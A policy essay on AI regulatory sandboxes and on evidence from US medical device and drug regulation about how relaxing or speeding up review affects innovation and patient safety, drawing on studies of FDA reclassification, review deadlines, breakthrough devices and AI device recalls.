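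Sandboxes also differ in who decides whether to relax a rule. In Utah the AI office negotiates with the agency that licenses doctors, and in the UK the financial regulator runs its own sandbox. The federal bill would give a central role to a White House office whose job is to promote technology. An agency such as the FDA knows more about the harms its rules prevent, but it may also defend rules that no longer do any good. A compromise would let the agency refuse to relax a rule but require it to publish its reasons.

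### Why firms may stay away

A sandbox works best when the regulator controls something a firm needs. A payment company cannot trade in the UK without the FCA's authorisation, and Doctronic cannot prescribe in Utah without the state's agreement. But most firms covered by the AI Act do not need anyone's permission to launch. The EU's sandboxes instead offer them advice, a useful document, and protection from fines they were unlikely to face during testing.

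Getting advice in a sandbox takes time, which can delay a product's launch. Suppose a start-up expects to earn €40,000 a month from its product, and a sandbox would delay the launch by four months but save €60,000 in legal fees. Taking part would leave the start-up €100,000 worse off. It makes sense only if the start-up thinks the advice will prevent an expensive mistake later, or that customers will pay more for a product with an exit report. If the start-up can go through the sandbox while it is still developing the product, with no delay, it would be €60,000 better off. This is a good reason to admit products early, even though the German companies joined too early to test anything.

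The Regulatory Review reports that critics also think continuing liability will put firms off. But if the firm does not pay for an injury during a test, the injured person or the public has to. Insurance would be a better solution, since it protects the victim and turns an unpredictable loss into a fixed cost for the firm.

Sandboxes also raise concerns about trade secrets, because an authority that has spent five months studying one firm's product may later advise a competitor with that knowledge in mind. The German report lists this among its unresolved questions. Under the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree. This makes firms more willing to join, but it limits what other firms can learn from the results, which is the main way a small sandbox could speed up an industry. In the UK, later crowdfunding platforms benefited because they could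 see what the FCA had accepted from the first one. The German authorities suggest attaching a publishable summary to each exit report, which might give rivals the legal conclusions without revealing the product's design.

### Capacity and competition between countries

Under the AI Act, sandboxes are supposed to give broad access and keep up with demand. The German authorities doubt that established sandboxes can do this, because each project needs so much attention. If all 27 EU countries took 12 systems a year, as Spain did, they would handle 324 a year in total. Regulators can use sandboxes of that size to answer difficult questions for other firms, but going through one can't be a normal step in bringing a product to market.

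Staffing is the main limit on AI sandboxes. A single medical product may require experts in AI, medical devices and data protection, who usually work for different agencies. As in finance, a sandbox may also take these experts away from supervising the rest of the market.

Countries will also differ in how strict they are, and Marcelin warns that firms may choose the least demanding sandbox. All EU countries must recognise each other's sandboxes, which should save firms from repeating the process but also makes this choice more tempting. If a lenient authority's exit report counts everywhere, firms have no reason to face a strict one. Competition between countries could also work well, if firms choose authorities that answer quickly and know their subject. For that to happen, customers and inspectors would have to be able to tell a careful report from a careless one, which is another argument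 for publishing the reports.

### What a proper evaluation would record

Supporters of AI sandboxes often cite evidence from finance. The Future of Life Institute, for example, says firms that completed testing in the FCA's sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. This is far more than the 15% increase that Cornelli and colleagues estimated, and a simple comparison with peers cannot rule out selection effects. The institute also mentions a 40% cut in the time to authorisation, which would be a real gain in speed, but selection effects could also explain it.

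The authority running an AI sandbox could produce much better evidence at little extra cost if it planned for this before admitting any firms. It would keep the names of the firms it turned away. If 40 suitable firms applied for 20 places, it could draw lots, so that only chance decided which were admitted. It would then record, for both groups, when each product went on sale, what compliance cost, and how many faults inspectors found in the first two years. Twenty firms in each group is too few to detect a small effect, so several countries would have to use the same measures and combine their results. The Council's recommendation gives them an opportunity to agree on those measures.

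Utah could run a proper experiment sooner, because its pilots involve many patients and not just a few firms. The state could offer the software to a random half of the patients who ask for it, while the others renew in the usual way. It would count days without medicine, hospital visits and harmful prescriptions in both groups. If 1% of ordinary renewals lead to a serious problem, the state would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. That is a lot for one start-up in one state, but feasible for a service that costs $4.

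The results would have to include people who drop out. A patient who has a bad experience may go back to her doctor, and the company would lose track of her when her case mattered most. Pharmacy and hospital records would still show what happened. Tracking should also continue after the agreement ends, because physicians may then stop checking, the company may add new drugs, and other firms may copy the product.

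## What happens when medical device approval is relaxed?

The FDA sometimes permanently relaxes its rules for every company that makes a certain type of medical device, unlike a sandbox, which covers only a few firms. Because the FDA has done this for some types and not others, and records both new products and reported injuries, researchers can check what happened to speed and safety. No study of sandboxes appears to have measured both.

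### Three classes of device

Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976, after thousands of lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths. The law sorts devices by risk:

- Class I covers low-risk devices such as elastic bandages. They must follow general rules, for example on labelling, but most can go on sale without a review.
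- Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as powered wheelchairs. The maker usually needs clearance under a procedure called 510(k), which means showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. It must have the same intended use, and any new technology in it must not raise new safety questions.
- Class III covers high-risk devices such as replacement heart valves. The maker generally needs premarket approval, usually with evidence from clinical trials.

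A device with no equivalent starts in Class III by default, unless its maker uses one of the special routes added since 1997.

The FDA checks whether a device resembles an older one before clearing it, and whether a device is safe and effective before granting it premarket approval. The second review takes an average of 1,200 hours per application, according to the US Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and approved 32. The maker of an approved device needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

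Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which reported that dealing with the FDA cost an average of $24 million for a 510(k) device and $75 million for one that needs premarket approval. The companies may have had an interest in making these figures look high.

### Approval as protection from lawsuits

In 1996 a surgeon treating Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter to 10 atmospheres, above its labelled limit of 8. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic in New York, arguing that the catheter's design and labelling were defective.

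The Supreme Court ruled against them by eight votes to one, because the FDA had given the catheter premarket approval. The 1976 law stops states from adding their own safety requirements to the federal ones, and the court decided that a jury's verdict against an approved design would be such a requirement. Patients can still sue a company for breaking the FDA's rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* notes that lower courts have disagreed about which claims this allows.

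A 510(k) clearance gives much less protection from lawsuits. In an earlier case, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court reasoned that the FDA had checked such devices for equivalence, not safety. Before that ruling, many courts had protected makers of Class II devices too. Makers of Class I devices have no approval to cite in their defense.

Supporters of the protection say the FDA's scientists are better than juries at balancing a device's benefits against its risks. Opponents reply that the FDA depends on what manufacturers tell it, and that lawsuits can reveal what manufacturers left out. They also worry that a company has little reason to improve an approved design if nobody can sue over it. If the opponents are right, removing both the review and the protection could make some devices safer.

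### Faster innovation after reclassification

Rogers studied two kinds of change. In the first, the FDA moved 12 types of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. In the second, it moved a larger number of types, including ventilator tubing and hospital beds, from Class II to Class I, mostly in 1996 and 1998.

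Rogers used difference-in-differences with three comparison groups. The preferred one consists of types with similar earlier records on measures such as patenting. The second consists of types with similar medical uses. For example, the FDA reclassified soft contact lenses for daily wear but left those for extended wear in Class III. The third group is types that the FDA reclassified only later. With the preferred group, the results were:

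| | Class III to II | Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patent filings | Up about 140% | Up about 60%, not statistically significant |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | Up about 315% | No data, since most Class I devices need no submission |
| New firms filing patents | Up about 165% | Up 72% |
| Price of procedures using the devices | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious adverse events | Up, but not significantly overall | Down |

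Some of these percentage changes start from very low numbers. The number of firms submitting their first device rose by 600% after a move to Class II, but that was from about one new firm every 14 years to one every two years for each type of device. The rise in patents is more substantial, from about eight a year to about 20.

Submissions jumped as soon as the FDA changed the devices' class. Rogers thinks many of these products already existed, either on firms' shelves or on sale in Europe. That is a gain in deployed capability, because American patients got devices that somebody had already invented. Patents rose gradually over the following years, which suggests that firms also did new research. Patents filed after the change received more citations, and one of them, for soft contact lenses, was worth an estimated $930 million. Rogers found no significant fall in patenting on closely related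 device types, so inventors do not seem to have simply switched from one type to another.

After a move to Class II, submissions rose most among firms with little FDA experience, by about 850%, compared with about 50% among the most experienced firms. This fits the earlier argument that the fixed costs of compliance burden newcomers most.

Rogers matched patents to devices by searching patent texts for words from the FDA's device descriptions, which also picked up some drug patents. When Rogers used a language model to remove non-device patents, the increase after a move to Class II was smaller in absolute terms but still about 155%. For moves to Class I, the language model filter showed a large increase, but a filter based on official patent categories showed almost none. The evidence that relaxed review speeds up invention is therefore strong for moves from Class III to Class II and weak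 for moves from Class II to Class I.

The fall in prices is also less certain than it looks. The estimate of 0.32 on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a fall of about 27%, and it covers only 15 types of device, six of which share two billing codes for blood tests. It also depends on links between devices and procedures that a language model produced. When Rogers instead used links drawn up by professional medical coders, which he judged less accurate, the fall was about 13%.

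### Did more patients come to harm?

After devices moved from Class III to Class II, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each type of device, from a baseline of one every four years. This increase was statistically significant with the preferred comparison group and remained so under three other statistical methods. Deaths also appeared to rise, by a little under one a year, though that estimate is much less certain. Rogers describes the rise in serious adverse events as insignificant, which is true of deaths, hospitalisations and other serious events combined.

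Wider use of the devices might explain the extra reports. In one version of the analysis, there were almost four times as many hospitalisations as there would have been without the change, and about four times as many new products arrived each year. But Rogers could not calculate the harm per use, because only three of the 12 device types had matching records of medical procedures.

Rogers's cost-benefit table includes about one extra death per device type each year, with a range from slightly fewer deaths to 2.4 more. Rogers values this harm at roughly $11 million a year and the extra patents at $32 million. On these figures, the benefit of relaxing approval outweighs the harm, but that is a weaker result than an improvement in both speed and safety.

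Moves from Class II to Class I look much better. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than they would otherwise have been, and deaths perhaps 40–70% lower. The chance that a device type had at least one new patent mentioning safety in a given year roughly doubled.

However, the reclassified types started with about 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year, and the estimated effect is a drop of 1.77 a year. A count can't fall by more than its starting value, so reports must have risen sharply for the comparison types and much less for the reclassified ones. Fiedler identified a likely reason for the general rise. The FDA's database began including reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, the same year as many of the reclassifications. If the comparison devices had always had more unreported problems, the new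 reports would make the reclassified devices look safer even if neither group's safety had changed.

Rogers has since tested this in several ways. Reports from sources other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison group, which is reassuring because the 1996 change did not affect them in the same way. Serious events per procedure fell relative to that group too, for the 15 types with suitable records. Recalls, which are hard to conceal, eventually fell by about half, but the two groups diverged only about seven years after reclassification. The recall data also begin in 2000, so we can't check whether the groups had similar records beforehand.

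The estimated improvement has varied between versions of the study. In slides for an earlier version, Rogers estimated that severe adverse events fell by 25%. There is good evidence that these devices did not become more dangerous, and fairly good evidence that they became safer, but how much safer is very uncertain.

### Could less review make a device safer?

Rogers suggests two reasons. One is that companies lost their protection from lawsuits. Suppose a design fault has a 20% chance of causing $10 million in damages, and fixing it costs $1 million. A company that nobody can sue saves money by leaving the fault alone, as long as the device meets the FDA's minimum. A large company that would have to pay damages faces an expected loss of $2 million, so it fixes the fault. But a small company with only $3 million in assets would go bankrupt after losing that much, so its expected loss is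 $600,000 and it still has no financial reason to fix the fault.

After devices moved to Class I, a company's chance of patenting a safety improvement rose by more than 150% among the largest firms and by less among small ones. Serious events also fell less at small firms. This comparison covers only publicly traded companies, so it leaves out the smallest start-ups, which have the least to lose in court.

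A further test came in 2015, when the FDA moved more than 200 types of device from Class II to Class I. The makers of most of these devices already had little protection from lawsuits, so the change removed the review without increasing their legal risk. Rogers found no significant change in serious events or recalls. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years.

Rogers takes this as evidence that lawsuits caused the earlier improvement. The result also shows that reclassification does not by itself make companies report fewer injuries. But Fiedler suspects that the 1990s result came partly from the expanding database. If so, we would also expect no effect in 2015, when the database was more settled, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

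The timing of *Lohr* also weakens the lawsuit explanation, though it does not refute it. In 1996 the Supreme Court weakened Class II devices' protection from lawsuits in general, so many types that stayed in Class II lost protection at about the same time as those that left. If lawsuits made the difference, both groups should have become safer. Yet Rogers finds fewer life-threatening events among the types that left, even compared with types that stayed in Class II until 2019. The explanation remains possible because courts continued to protect some Class II devices.

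The 2015 result may be the study's most useful evidence for the claim that rules can be relaxed without loss of safety. It shows much more entry with no detectable harm, and it does not depend on disputed changes in the law or the database.

The other proposed reason is maturity. When a technology is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and a review before sale may catch some of them. Once engineers understand the failures and write standards to prevent them, the same review finds little. Rogers measured the age of each device type from its first clinical study, patent or FDA submission, and found that older types had better safety results after reclassification. On average, the estimated effect on safety changed from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves from Class III to II, and at 63 years for moves from Class II to I.

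These ages are too uncertain to use as legal limits. The first comes from only 25 types of device, including some that companies had asked the FDA to reclassify, and the second comes from a very slight slope. The general pattern is more believable. Unfortunately, innovation among Class III devices rose most for the youngest types, so relaxing review brought the largest gains in speed where it was most likely to reduce safety.

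### The FDA did not choose at random

The FDA relaxes its rules for devices that it thinks no longer need them. In 1996 it ranked Class II device types by a formula that gave weight to past injuries. Rogers approximates the formula by multiplying yearly deaths by 0.38, serious injuries by 0.30 and lesser injuries by 0.12, and adding the results. A device type with one death and two serious injuries a year would score 0.98 and be a poor candidate for relaxed rules. In 1998 the FDA's conditions for relaxing the rules included no reported deaths in earlier years.

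Rogers dealt with this by comparing devices with similar past records. The timing was also hard to predict. The change for soft contact lenses, for example, took about ten years, largely because the evidence was in companies' confidential applications. Rogers excluded cases in which a company had requested the change from the main analysis, because patents for those devices jumped in the year of the announcement. Those companies may have made their requests just when they had something new to sell.

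These steps help to show that reclassification caused the changes in the devices the FDA chose, but not what would happen if it relaxed the rules for others. Fiedler notes that the 12 types the FDA moved out of Class III were very different from those it left there, and none of the 12 keeps a patient alive. He also wonders why the FDA had put the other reclassified types in Class II if they were so similar to the devices Rogers compared them with. Rogers estimates that more than 80% of Class III types are over 30 years old and suggests that many could move to a lower class. But an old type of device with well-understood faults, such as a pacemaker, can still kill its user when it fails.

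Fiedler is also unsure how much society gained. Rogers puts the benefit of a move from Class II to Class I at about $53 million a year per device type, mostly by counting a fifth of the rise in companies' share prices when they receive new patents. Rogers assumes the other four fifths comes at competitors' expense. Fiedler questions whether a fifth is the right share and notes that the calculation omits the cost of the research.

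### The first device of its kind

Rogers's results come from established device types, so they provide little evidence about devices with no predecessor. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) examined these new devices and found that the first high-risk device of a new kind spent 34% longer in FDA review than the second, a difference of 7.2 months. Stern estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the expense of bringing such a device to market.

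Stern found that FDA approval times had little to do with how novel a device was. The main cause of delay was that companies did not know what evidence to submit and the FDA did not know how to judge it. According to the Smith School of Business's *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device.

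This is some of the most direct evidence that a clear standard can speed up a product without weakening the requirements for approval, but it is not conclusive. The FDA tends to write guidance after it has gained some experience, and that experience might have shortened later reviews anyway. Stern also measured time, not harm. *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices* (Stern, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) found that high-risk heart devices with shorter reviews were more likely to have adverse-event reports. Speed alone is a poor sign of quality, since a review can be short because everyone knew what to submit or because the reviewers missed something.

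Being first is especially hard for small companies. Firms short of money made up a 25–52% smaller share of the first entrants to new device markets than of later entrants. The first applicant has to educate the FDA about the new device, and its competitors benefit from the resulting guidance, much as they do with sandboxes.

### When more testing is worth the wait

Grennan and Town studied data from 2004 to 2013 on coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open blocked arteries. Both the US and the EU treated stents as high-risk devices, but the US required much stronger evidence that they worked. A typical stent had been through trials with 1,313 people before it reached patients in the US, compared with 280 before it entered the EU. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the US ten months later on average.

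To find out whether the extra evidence was useful, Grennan and Town looked at how European doctors used stents already on sale there, some of which were also in American trials. Over about two years, typical use of the stents in trials rose 2.7-fold relative to the number of patients who received no stent, and the differences in use between them shrank by more than half. For the other stents, use rose only about 1.6-fold and the differences barely changed. Doctors seem to have learned from the trial results, using good stents more confidently and abandoning bad ones. For example, when the final trial of a promising stent called CoStar showed that it worked less well than its rivals, its share of the European market collapsed.

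The pattern could have reflected better marketing by the larger companies that run American trials. To check, Grennan and Town looked at balloon catheters, which doctors use in the same operations and which faced similar requirements in both places. They found no sign of the same learning with the catheters.

Grennan and Town then built a model to weigh the better information that testing provides against the delay and reduced choice it causes. In the version published in 2020, they conclude that American testing requirements were statistically indistinguishable from the best possible policy, while the EU would have benefited from more testing. In the earlier paper, they estimate that gain at 5–8%. This supports Carpenter and colleagues' theory that approval can increase use by making buyers more confident.

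The model applies to products already developed, so it does not count inventions that companies abandon because testing is too expensive. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the EU's newer and stricter device law, describes a 2026 model of that missing effect. Long assessments use up part of a patent's life, and this second model predicts that three extra years of patent protection for Class III devices would increase development effort for the European market by about 13%, though nobody has observed this effect either.

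### Which stage are AI products in?

The three studies cover devices at different stages, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether approval helps. For the first device of a kind, much of the delay comes from confusion about what to submit, and guidance can reduce that delay without weakening the test. Stents were at a middle stage. The first had reached the US only in 1994, and companies kept introducing new designs that varied in quality in ways doctors could not easily see, so large trials were worthwhile. Review is less useful for devices such as ventilator tubing, whose faults people have understood for decades.

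AI products are spread across these stages. Software that measures the size of the heart on a scan has one fixed task, and testers can run it on thousands of stored scans with known answers, so it is a plausible candidate for a standard and a light review. A language model that drafts radiology reports, like the one in the UK's AI Airlock, is closer to Stern's first devices, because regulators are still working out how to test it. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* applies Stern's ideas to medical software in Europe and finds that a lack of knowledge can keep companies, especially start-ups, out of the market. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions by an unfamiliar method, so the long record of doctors renewing them does not show how the software might fail.

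The number of years a type of device has existed is therefore a poor guide for AI. Programs that look for tumours in mammograms have existed for decades, but a new one may have little in common with them beyond its purpose. The FDA's categories may not reflect such a change, since the agency can treat a device as equivalent to an older one even if it uses different technology. If a company replaces the underlying model every few months, some of what doctors learned about the old version may no longer apply.

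However, AI products might mature in much less than 30 years, because one program can handle a million cases in the time it takes surgeons to implant a few thousand stents. But people learn little from wide use unless somebody checks the results. Grennan and Town found that European doctors learned practically nothing about stents from using them, and note that nobody was systematically linking each stent to the patient's outcome. They estimate that if such tracking were free and as informative as a trial, the benefits from stents could rise by as much as 19%. An AI company already has a record of every answer its software gives, so the main task is to connect those records to patients' later health.

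Even when an AI product is mature, its maker may not meet Rogers's other condition, which is having enough money to pay for the harm the product causes. Many AI health companies are start-ups. Rogers suggests requiring firms below a certain size to carry insurance, so that insurers have a reason to charge careless firms more and insist on precautions. That would work only if insurers could judge the risk of a new AI system, and at an early stage they may know as little about it as the regulator does.

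## Have faster approval routes kept patients safe?

A regulator can try to finish a review sooner instead of dropping it. It can work to deadlines, put promising products at the front of the queue, or approve future changes to a product in advance. The FDA has tried all three, and its longest record is with deadlines for new medicines.

### Deadlines for new drugs

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs that offered a significant improvement on existing treatments and 12 months for most others, which was cut to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

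In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report that drug approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two thirds of the fall, or six or seven months per drug, to the 1992 act and its renewals.

The FDA also began approving many drugs just before their review deadlines. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that the agency was about eight times as likely to approve a drug with a six-month deadline in the sixth month of review as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about one-twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992.

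In 2008 Daniel Carpenter examined what happened to these last-minute drugs, working with Zucker and Avorn. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings but said that the agency's records had missed many too. After corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

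Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. At the 5% rate, we would expect four or five of the 88 drugs to have problems, so the finding depends on eight or nine extra drugs. A few missing warnings could therefore change it substantially.

The 2012 study extended the data to 2007 and adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues suspect the problem arises late in the review, when officials should be settling the label and deciding how to tell doctors about the risks. If so, the FDA may have been right to approve many of these drugs, but should have approved them with different warnings.

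Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, redid the analysis after correcting what they considered clear errors and accounting for other plausible influences. They found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter's team had a published finding to defend.

Even if difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more problems later, that can't be the whole explanation. The comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, and we would expect some of the most difficult cases to be among them.

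Deadlines that no law imposed also provide evidence that rushing does harm. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Those drugs are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The finding also means that abolishing legal deadlines would not stop officials from rushing.

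### Did faster drug review do more good than harm?

The deadline studies compare some drugs with others under the same system, so they can't show whether patients were better off before 1992. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to answer that question in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*. They used sales data to estimate how much patients and companies gained from getting drugs earlier, and converted the gain into the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life.

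To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs submitted in the programme's first ten years and later withdrawn for safety reasons. They assumed that faster reviews caused every withdrawal and that none of these drugs had helped anybody. Even with these assumptions, the estimated loss was about 56,000 years of life. Subtracting this from the lowest estimate of the benefit leaves a net gain of 84,000 years.

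Philipson and colleagues call their estimate of the harm an extreme upper bound, but it covers only drugs that left the market. If a drug stayed on sale and got its black box warning three years late, the estimate omits any injuries in those three years. The benefits are also uncertain, because they are estimated from what people and insurers paid for drugs, not from survival records. In a later summary, Philipson and Sun valued faster review at $18–31 billion and put the safety cost at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. If the lowest benefit and the highest cost are both right, the gain is only $1.4 billion.

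Faster review may well have helped patients overall while the rush before each deadline hurt some of them. The 1992 act paid for more reviewers and also set deadlines with a financial penalty, but a government could do one without the other. Extra reviewers can shorten the wait without anyone working less carefully, whereas a deadline with a penalty gives officials a reason to stop before they have finished. A regulator could keep the fees and the staff but allow a few more weeks when a drug's label isn't ready. The FDA began to apply its deadlines less strictly in 2008.

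### A fast lane for breakthrough devices

The Breakthrough Devices Program, which Congress put into law in 2016, gives selected medical devices more attention from the FDA and, in some cases, lets them reach patients with less evidence. To qualify, a device must promise more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition and meet one of four other criteria, such as using a breakthrough technology or having no approved alternative. The company only has to show a reasonable expectation that the device could work better than standard care, and it can do so without a clinical study.

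Once admitted, the company gets quicker answers, access to senior officials and priority when it applies for permission to sell. The FDA may also accept simpler trials, such as ones that measure a change in a blood test instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. If the device needs full premarket approval, the company may be able to collect some of the evidence after sales begin.

By 30 June 2026 the FDA had admitted 1,320 devices to its breakthrough programme and authorised 210 of them for sale, according to the agency's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page. A year earlier it had authorised 160. The programme is no longer a small exception, since it accounted for 42 of the 120 novel devices the FDA authorised in 2024.

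Johnson (2026), in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, matched the first 160 authorised devices to the FDA's recall records and found that companies had recalled 17 of them. Sixteen of these recalls were for problems likely to be temporary or treatable. The most serious recall was of a catheter for placing a heart valve, because part of the catheter could break during the operation. The fault affected six patients and injured at least one, though not fatally.

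This figure is hard to interpret. More than a third of the 160 devices had been on sale for less than 18 months, so the share will probably rise as they age. Johnson did not calculate the recall rate for similar devices outside the programme. A recall can also mean that a company spotted a minor fault quickly and fixed it. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) cites earlier research in which devices that received priority review were recalled sooner and more often than those in the ordinary queue. That comparison is more useful, although the FDA gives priority to unusual devices, which may be riskier anyway.

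It is just as hard to tell whether the programme saves time. For 46 devices with a known admission date, the average wait from admission to authorisation was 3.2 years, but nobody knows how long authorisation would have taken without the programme. Some companies withdrew their applications so that they could join the programme first. One attraction was the prospect of quick coverage by Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people.

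The FDA could make a proper study possible by publishing more. It does not name breakthrough devices until they are authorised, and it rarely explains which requirements it relaxed for each one. Johnson found only three approval documents that described changes to a trial or other rules. Researchers therefore can't compare breakthrough devices that had ordinary trials with those that had lighter ones.

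### Less review and fewer lawsuits

Johnson mainly objects to combining lighter review with protection from lawsuits. The protection from full premarket approval probably applies even when the FDA has accepted weaker evidence than usual. The company then faces less scrutiny before the sale and a lower risk of being sued afterward, and the patient carries more of the risk.

The problem does not arise for every device in the programme. Stanford Law School reports that more than half of those authorised in 2024 went through the 510(k) route, which gives them little of this protection. But it is odd that so many breakthrough devices took a route meant for devices equivalent to older ones.

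Johnson proposes that Congress suspend the protection from lawsuits for breakthrough devices until the company has completed the studies it postponed and the FDA is satisfied with them. Suppose a study costs $5 million and insurance against lawsuits costs $2 million a year. The company saves nothing by finishing early under the present rules, but under Johnson's proposal, finishing in two years instead of five would save it $6 million in insurance, which is more than the study costs.

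Companies sometimes neglect studies they have promised. The drug Makena went on sale through a similar fast route, and its maker finished the required study three years late. The FDA then concluded that the evidence did not show the drug worked, but the company refused to withdraw it and fought the agency's attempts to remove it.

A critic could reply that suspending the protection would expose companies to lawsuits when a device's risks are least known and insurance is most expensive. This might lead a start-up to abandon a useful device. It would do less harm to the established companies, such as Abbott and Medtronic, that have had the most breakthrough devices authorised.

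The other proposals concern supervision. Johnson wants the FDA to watch these devices more closely and remove them from the programme if early results are poor. New fees on applicants, with discounts for small firms, could pay for the extra staff. Congress could also limit the number of devices in the programme at once, much as the UK's financial sandbox used to admit firms in cohorts. More staff may be the most urgent need. According to Stanford Law School, Congress's audit office concluded in December 2025 that the FDA had too few staff to oversee recalls even of ordinary devices.

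### Software that changes after approval

Another difficulty is that each significant change to a medical device normally needs the FDA's permission. This is a bigger problem for AI than for a heart valve, which stays the same from year to year, because a company may want to retrain its software every few months. Companies may therefore save up their improvements for one large update, or leave the software as it is.

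Leaving a medical AI tool unchanged is not always safe, because the way hospitals use it can change. Suppose a tool looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays so that a radiologist can read the urgent ones first, and it catches 92% of cases. Then hospitals start using portable X-ray machines, whose pictures are less sharp, and on those images the same software catches only 85%.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve some changes in advance, through what it calls a predetermined change control plan. For the X-ray tool, a plan could work like this:

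1. The company describes the change it expects to make, which is retraining the tool on pictures from portable machines. It could not use this plan to start looking for tumours, because that would give the tool a new purpose.
2. It sets out how it will collect the pictures, retrain the tool and test it. The new version must catch at least 90% of collapsed lungs on portable machines and still catch 92% on ordinary ones, with no more false alarms than before.
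3. It assesses what could go wrong. For example, the tool might improve on blurred pictures but get worse on sharp ones, which is why the tests cover both.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original tool and authorises both.
5. When the company has retrained the tool, it runs the tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application, tell hospitals what has changed and keep a record. If it fails, the company cannot release it under the plan.

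Speed and safety can improve together here. Suppose hospitals use the tool on 200 portable X-rays a month that show a collapsed lung, and the new version catches 91% of them instead of 85%. It would find 12 more each month, so waiting six months for a separate review would mean missing 72 that it would have caught.

The benefit depends on how good the tests are, since nobody at the FDA reviews the new version before its release. Suppose the company tests on 300 portable pictures of collapsed lungs, and the new version's true rate is 88%, below the 90% pass mark. It has about a one-in-six chance of passing by luck. If the company tries five such versions, each on fresh pictures, the chance that at least one passes is almost 60%. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or make the company retest any version that passes on new pictures.

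A plan also works only for changes the company can foresee. Retraining an X-ray tool on new images is fairly predictable. But a company whose product runs on another company's language model may not know what the next model will be like, so it would struggle to list the risks in advance. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024, so there has been little time to build a safety record.

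### Certifying the developer instead of the product

The FDA had begun a bolder pilot, called Pre-Cert, in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Roche and Samsung. It planned to examine how well each company develops, tests and monitors its software. Companies it judged excellent could then launch low-risk products without a review and riskier ones after a shorter review, and would share data on how the products performed in use.

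The pilot ended in September 2022. The FDA concluded that fast-changing software could benefit from a new approach, but that the agency could not put the pilot's approach into practice under existing law. It could not make the companies provide more information than the law already required. It also had few suitable products to try the method on, and any new product category it created would have been open to companies outside the pilot. The agency said a new approach would need new legislation.

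So the pilot doesn't show whether certified companies would have made safer products or launched them sooner. Even with better legislation, certifying companies would have a weakness, because a careful company can still make a bad product, especially in a field it doesn't know. A change control plan requires the regulator to trust a company with much less, because it covers one product and a list of specific changes.

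### How often companies recall AI devices

Most AI devices reach the US market through the ordinary routes, and the FDA's public list of AI devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025. They are also becoming common in the FDA's breakthrough programme, which is meant to speed up review. Of the 25 breakthrough devices authorised in the first half of 2026, at least ten use AI, judging by the FDA's list. They include software that checks electrocardiograms for heart disease and a system that warns of sepsis. Seven of the ten went through the 510(k) route, which often requires no clinical trial.

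*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum, looked at 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning the company had not reported testing them on patients or patient data before authorisation. This suggests that some early recalls were for faults that better testing would have found. Grennan and Town similarly found that large trials of heart stents before sale were worth the delay.

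But the study could not show that missing tests caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investors may push these companies to launch early. The companies also tend to have more customers, who find more faults, and more staff to handle complaints. A small company's faulty program might never be recalled because only three hospitals use it and none has noticed the fault.

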